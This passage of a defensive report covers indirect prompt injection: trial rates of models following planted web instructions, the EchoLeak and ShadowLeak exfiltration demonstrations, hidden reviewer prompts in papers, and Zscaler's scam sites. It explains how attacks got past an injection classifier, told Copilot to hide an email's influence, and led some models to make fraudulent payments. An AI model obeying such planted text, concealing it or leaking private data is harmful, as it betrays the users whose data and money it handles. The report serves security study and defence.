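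The search misses all manipulation that contains no instructions. For example, the comment that credits Tarnwell with removing 99% of lead contains no phrase that distinguishes it from an honest customer's comment. So the commercial network of 3,755 accounts described earlier, whose promotional articles AI assistants cited, could be far more influential than its absence from such a count suggests.

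Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections in Common Crawl between November 2025 and February 2026, after the date of their own snapshot. The 32% figure doesn't show how many pages were affected.

### How page structure changes the result

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow these instructions by asking 13 models to summarise 100 real pages, each containing a distinct injection. They supplied every page in four formats, for 5,200 trials, and checked each answer by hand.

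| What the model received | Followed the planted instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

With plain text, small models followed the instruction 8% of the time and the other groups of models 2.4–3.4%. The study's introduction compares the 8% for small models with 0.2–1.1% for the other formats, but those lower figures cover all 13 models. The comparable plain-text rate across all 13 is 3.9%.

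Khodayari and colleagues attribute the drop to clues in the page's structure. The model can see from source code that a sentence was in a comment or hidden by styling, whereas in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article.

Failures complicate the comparison, because HTML and full responses were often too long for a model to process. Excluding failed runs would raise their rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so failures cannot explain most of the difference. However, failures were most common among small models, which were also the easiest to manipulate. The snapshot is a cleaner comparison because it had few failures and the same 1.1% rate, although it may omit some hidden text. Plain text omits headers, so any header instructions in the sample could not have worked in that format, and the rate for instructions that reached a model may be higher than 3.9%.

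Closed-source models pointed out the injected instruction in 25.1% of runs, the highest share of any group. In six runs across the study, a model identified the instruction but followed it anyway.

Stripping pages to plain text saves a research agent computation, but its generator then cannot distinguish an article from a hidden note or a reader's comment. Keeping the page structure preserves these distinctions and lets each part be labeled separately, as PIPES does. Keeping the structure would help much less with the Tarnwell claim, which is in ordinary visible text.

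The trials tested one summary at a time, without tools. Most of the planted texts were crude, such as instructions to replace the summary with random numbers, which a model is unlikely to follow. These low rates are compatible with the much higher ones in adversarial tests, where attackers tailored their text to a particular task and revised it after each failure.

### Incidents and how far they went

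Reports of incidents often mix researchers' demonstrations with attacks by people who meant to profit. The table separates them.

| Case | Component at risk | Who planted the text | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion on a supplements forum, 2026 | Research agents | Companies, according to the moderators | The forum restricted discussion of two topics |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Assistants that read private files | Security researchers | Data left the system in a demonstration |
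| Hidden prompts in preprints, 2025 | Judges | The papers' authors | At least 18 manuscripts, with no known change to a decision |
| Traps in conference papers, 2026 | Judges | Conference organisers | 795 reviews contained the planted phrases |
| Fake software and cryptocurrency sites, 2026 | Agents that browse and pay | Scammers | Live websites, with no named victims |

The reports of these cases do not identify anyone who lost money or private data because an AI system obeyed planted text. Such losses would be hard to detect, since the victim may see only an ordinary answer.

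### A forum that found itself targeted

The Reddit forum r/biohackers covers supplements, experimental drugs and ways to live longer. In late May 2026, its moderators announced that they were banning new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators said that companies selling these products had been posting on the forum to influence AI search tools, a practice marketers call AI-engine optimisation. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Wikipedia editors have noticed a similar flood of promotional material.

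The clearest harm was to the forum's members, who lost part of their discussion. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the case as one in which harm occurred. Its AI-generated explanation cites damage to the community's information and trust, not evidence that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice. One moderator worried about such advice and asked how the forum could "prevent actual physical harm", according to TechSpot. Reddit replied that it uses human reviewers and automated systems to remove manipulative content, but the promotional posts increasingly resemble normal conversation.

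Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov connect the moderators' decision to publicity about their forum experiments. The moderators' statement describes what companies were already doing, so the research may have drawn attention to the problem but did not create it. In the researchers' simulation with supplement questions, the planted text reached the agent in only 99 of 460 runs. The main obstacle was getting the text retrieved, which a company can make more likely by posting in many threads.

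Old or unserious text can cause the same problem without an attacker. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recall that Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue in pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old Reddit joke. They also describe a Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade. Moderators therefore may not remove a false page before a research agent reads it.

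### EchoLeak and assistants that read private files

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June.

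In the demonstration, an outsider emailed an employee instructions that looked like ordinary business text, which helped the email get past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into the address of an outside resource in its answer. The employee's software requested that resource automatically, which sent the details out of the company. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything.

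The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have had no sign that an outsider had influenced the answer. If a program outside the model had kept a record of retrieved documents, that record could have revealed the email's role afterwards. It would not have stopped the leak unless the program also checked it before allowing the request.

EchoLeak is not known to have been used in a real attack. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and the US cybersecurity agency's assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, based on what an attacker could have done. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft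 365 Copilot* reports Aim Security's warning that the technique might also work on other AI applications.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection that took data from an AI system in commercial use. But Willison lists earlier demonstrations of data theft against commercial systems, including ChatGPT in April 2023, Google Bard in November 2023 and Slack in August 2024. The claim that EchoLeak was first is therefore more plausible if it covers only attacks that need no click. Willison adds that companies fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This limits the damage but doesn't make the model better at recognising instructions from outsiders.

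In a similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email with visually hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT Deep Research, a research agent. The agent could find private information in the inbox and send it out while visiting a web page. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the visit came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer could miss it. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

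STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists another injection flaw in Copilot, with a severity of 7.1 and no known exploitation. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the user to take some action. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a browser extension forged a user's click and made Claude for Chrome read private Google data. Labelling outside pages would not have prevented that attack, because it did not depend on planted web text.

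### Hidden prompts for reviewers

The best-documented attempts to influence AI judges in ordinary use come from scientific peer review. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions for AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review). Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to the copy of the article in AI Incident Database's *Preprints Reportedly from Researchers from Multiple Universities Allegedly Contain Covert AI Prompts* (2025).

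*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) repeated the search in July 2025 and found 18 such papers. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked for acceptance and two asked for both. The other three specified which strengths the model should praise and which minor weaknesses it should mention, much like a replacement rubric. The total is a minimum because authors could include an instruction in a confidential submission and remove it from the public copy.

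Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because all the instructions helped the authors. A neutral trap would reveal the use of AI without improving the paper's chances.

Nobody has shown that the planted instructions earned any of these 18 papers a better review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions and saw no clear benefit, because the model already rated the paper highly without it and still listed weaknesses when it was included. The study then designed stronger prompts. Lin's tests also found no effect when the person using the model had asked for critical comments. Earlier laboratory work had shown that planted text could raise review scores considerably under more favourable conditions.

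An author can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. Lin suggests comparing the text stored in a file with the text that software reads from an image of the page. This comparison would reveal invisible instructions in a manuscript or the faint comment in the forum thread, but it would not detect persuasive writing that is visible.

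### When organisers hide the instructions

Organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later used the same technique to catch reviewers who broke a ban on language models. They had assigned some reviewers to this policy, and those reviewers had agreed to it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every paper telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows more than 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

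The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews, and a person checked each case. They rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers. Hidden text therefore changed what AI systems wrote in ordinary use, although the people who planted it were enforcing a rule. These counts are weak evidence of how often such instructions work, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model and then edited out the phrases, or used a model that ignored the instruction.

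In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the organisers' instruction more than 80% of the time. Khodayari and colleagues measured only 3.9% on web pages. One likely reason is that the organisers requested a small addition to a review the model was already writing, whereas most web injections told the model to abandon its task. A planted comment that merely asks for a mention of Tarnwell is more like the organisers' instruction. The models and documents also differed, so the size of the gap cannot be attributed to the wording alone.

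The 2026 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also hid instructions in papers submitted to it. One reviewer initially rejected a paper because he assumed its authors had planted the text, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He reversed the decision after finding similar text in a second paper. Someone who correctly detects hidden text can therefore still respond wrongly if nobody has recorded who inserted it.

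Conferences have begun to assign responsibility for hidden instructions. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treats a hidden instruction that leads to a positive AI-written review as collusion. Its 2026 policy holds the author responsible for requesting the review and the reviewer responsible for submitting it. Journals are less consistent. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance.

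Another response is to give the judge less power. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added AI-written reviews to the human ones for every paper at its 2026 conference. Lin explains that the AI reviews contain no scores and that people make the final decision. A hidden instruction could still bias the comments, but it could not get a paper accepted by itself. Similarly, the judge in the water-filter pipeline could report problems to the editor without being able to publish the guide.

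### Live attacks in 2026

Criminals have also built websites to deceive agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In both, the attackers raised their sites' search rankings and then hid instructions in parts of the page that people do not see.

One site imitated the documentation of a software library and told coding agents to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency for a $3 licence key, supposedly needed to fix an error. It also tried to cheat human programmers. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real DeBank.

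Zscaler tested its own agent on these sites with 26 models, and four of them made the fraudulent payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the imitation DeBank site to be legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model was fooled when it also received the genuine site. The campaigns were real, but these failures happened in Zscaler's sandbox and do not show that customers lost money.

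The DeBank test supports giving a judge trusted evidence from outside the page under review. This works well for impersonation because the judge can compare the page with the genuine site, but the laboratory in the Tarnwell claim has no genuine counterpart for such a comparison.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term *lethal trifecta* for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content to have the agent collect the data and send it to them. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both relied on this combination. Willison's best-known advice is that people who assemble their own tools should avoid it entirely.

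Some forms of outside communication are easy to overlook. Loading an image or opening a web address counts, just as sending an email does, because the address can contain stolen information. A research agent therefore has two of the three abilities by default.

The agent in the water-filter pipeline reads only public pages, so it has no secrets to leak. If the website also gave it access to customers' emails or unpublished prices, the forum comment could be used to steal them. Moving the private data to the generator would not necessarily solve the problem, because notes from the forum could carry the planted instruction there, and the generator might be able to send data out by loading an image. An operator has to check the whole pipeline, including what each stage passes to the next, for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

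### What the advice agrees on, and where it conflicts

In December 2025, David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that prompt injection has no clean technical fix like the one for SQL injection. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranked prompt injection as the top threat to language-model applications in 2025. Reddy and Gujral match the individual steps of EchoLeak to controls in the general security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has mainly contributed evidence from the competition it helped run.

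| Source | Labelling and screening outside text | Limiting what a fooled component can do |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Marking text as data can make attacks harder but cannot give the model a firm boundary | Limit the damage that a confused model can cause |
| OWASP | Treat outside content as untrusted and filter out known injection phrases | Counts "excessive agency", or more power than a task needs, as a separate risk |
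| NIST's general controls | Control how information flows between parts of a system | Give each part only the access it needs |
| OpenAI's instruction hierarchy | Train models to rank instructions by who gave them | Sets no limits on tools |
| Reddy and Gujral | Tag outside text and keep it apart from internal documents | Restrict access to data and what an answer can link to or load |
| Willison | Models cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow | Never combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication |

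The sources disagree most clearly about filtering. OWASP recommends it, and Khodayari and colleagues note that a defence aimed at their 54 common templates could stop most of the injections they found. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The two positions partly concern different threats. A filter can easily remove the copied text that an agent meets by accident, but the EchoLeak demonstration shows that someone who studies a particular filter can write an attack that gets past it. Filters must also avoid blocking pages that only discuss injection, which made up more than half of the matching pages in Common Crawl.

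Sources also disagree about labels that a model has to interpret. Reddy and Gujral recommend wrapping outside emails in tags and telling the model never to follow commands inside them. OpenAI trains its models to respect such distinctions, but David C and Willison both regard them as unreliable. Page structure reduced obedience in the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, which is a reason to keep it, but some models still followed instructions they had identified as planted. An operator who puts only a tag between a forum comment and the publishing tool is relying on the weaker part of this advice.

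The advice also differs on how much usefulness to give up. Reddy and Gujral want to keep an assistant that reads both internal and outside material, and protect it with several defences. They report that Microsoft introduced options to exclude outside communications from some of Copilot's work, and acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. Willison's rule separates the two more strictly, which would prevent many useful tasks that combine private files with the web. A buyer's guide loses little under the stricter rule, because the research agent can do its job without private data.

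Nearly all of these recommendations concern stolen data or unauthorised actions. An operator could follow every row of the table and still publish the false lead figure, because the pipeline would be reading public pages, using only permitted tools and publishing to the page the editor chose. The closest thing to practical advice on this problem in the incidents is comparing claims with a trusted source, which protected Zscaler's agent, and having a human editor who can reject claims that lack such a source.
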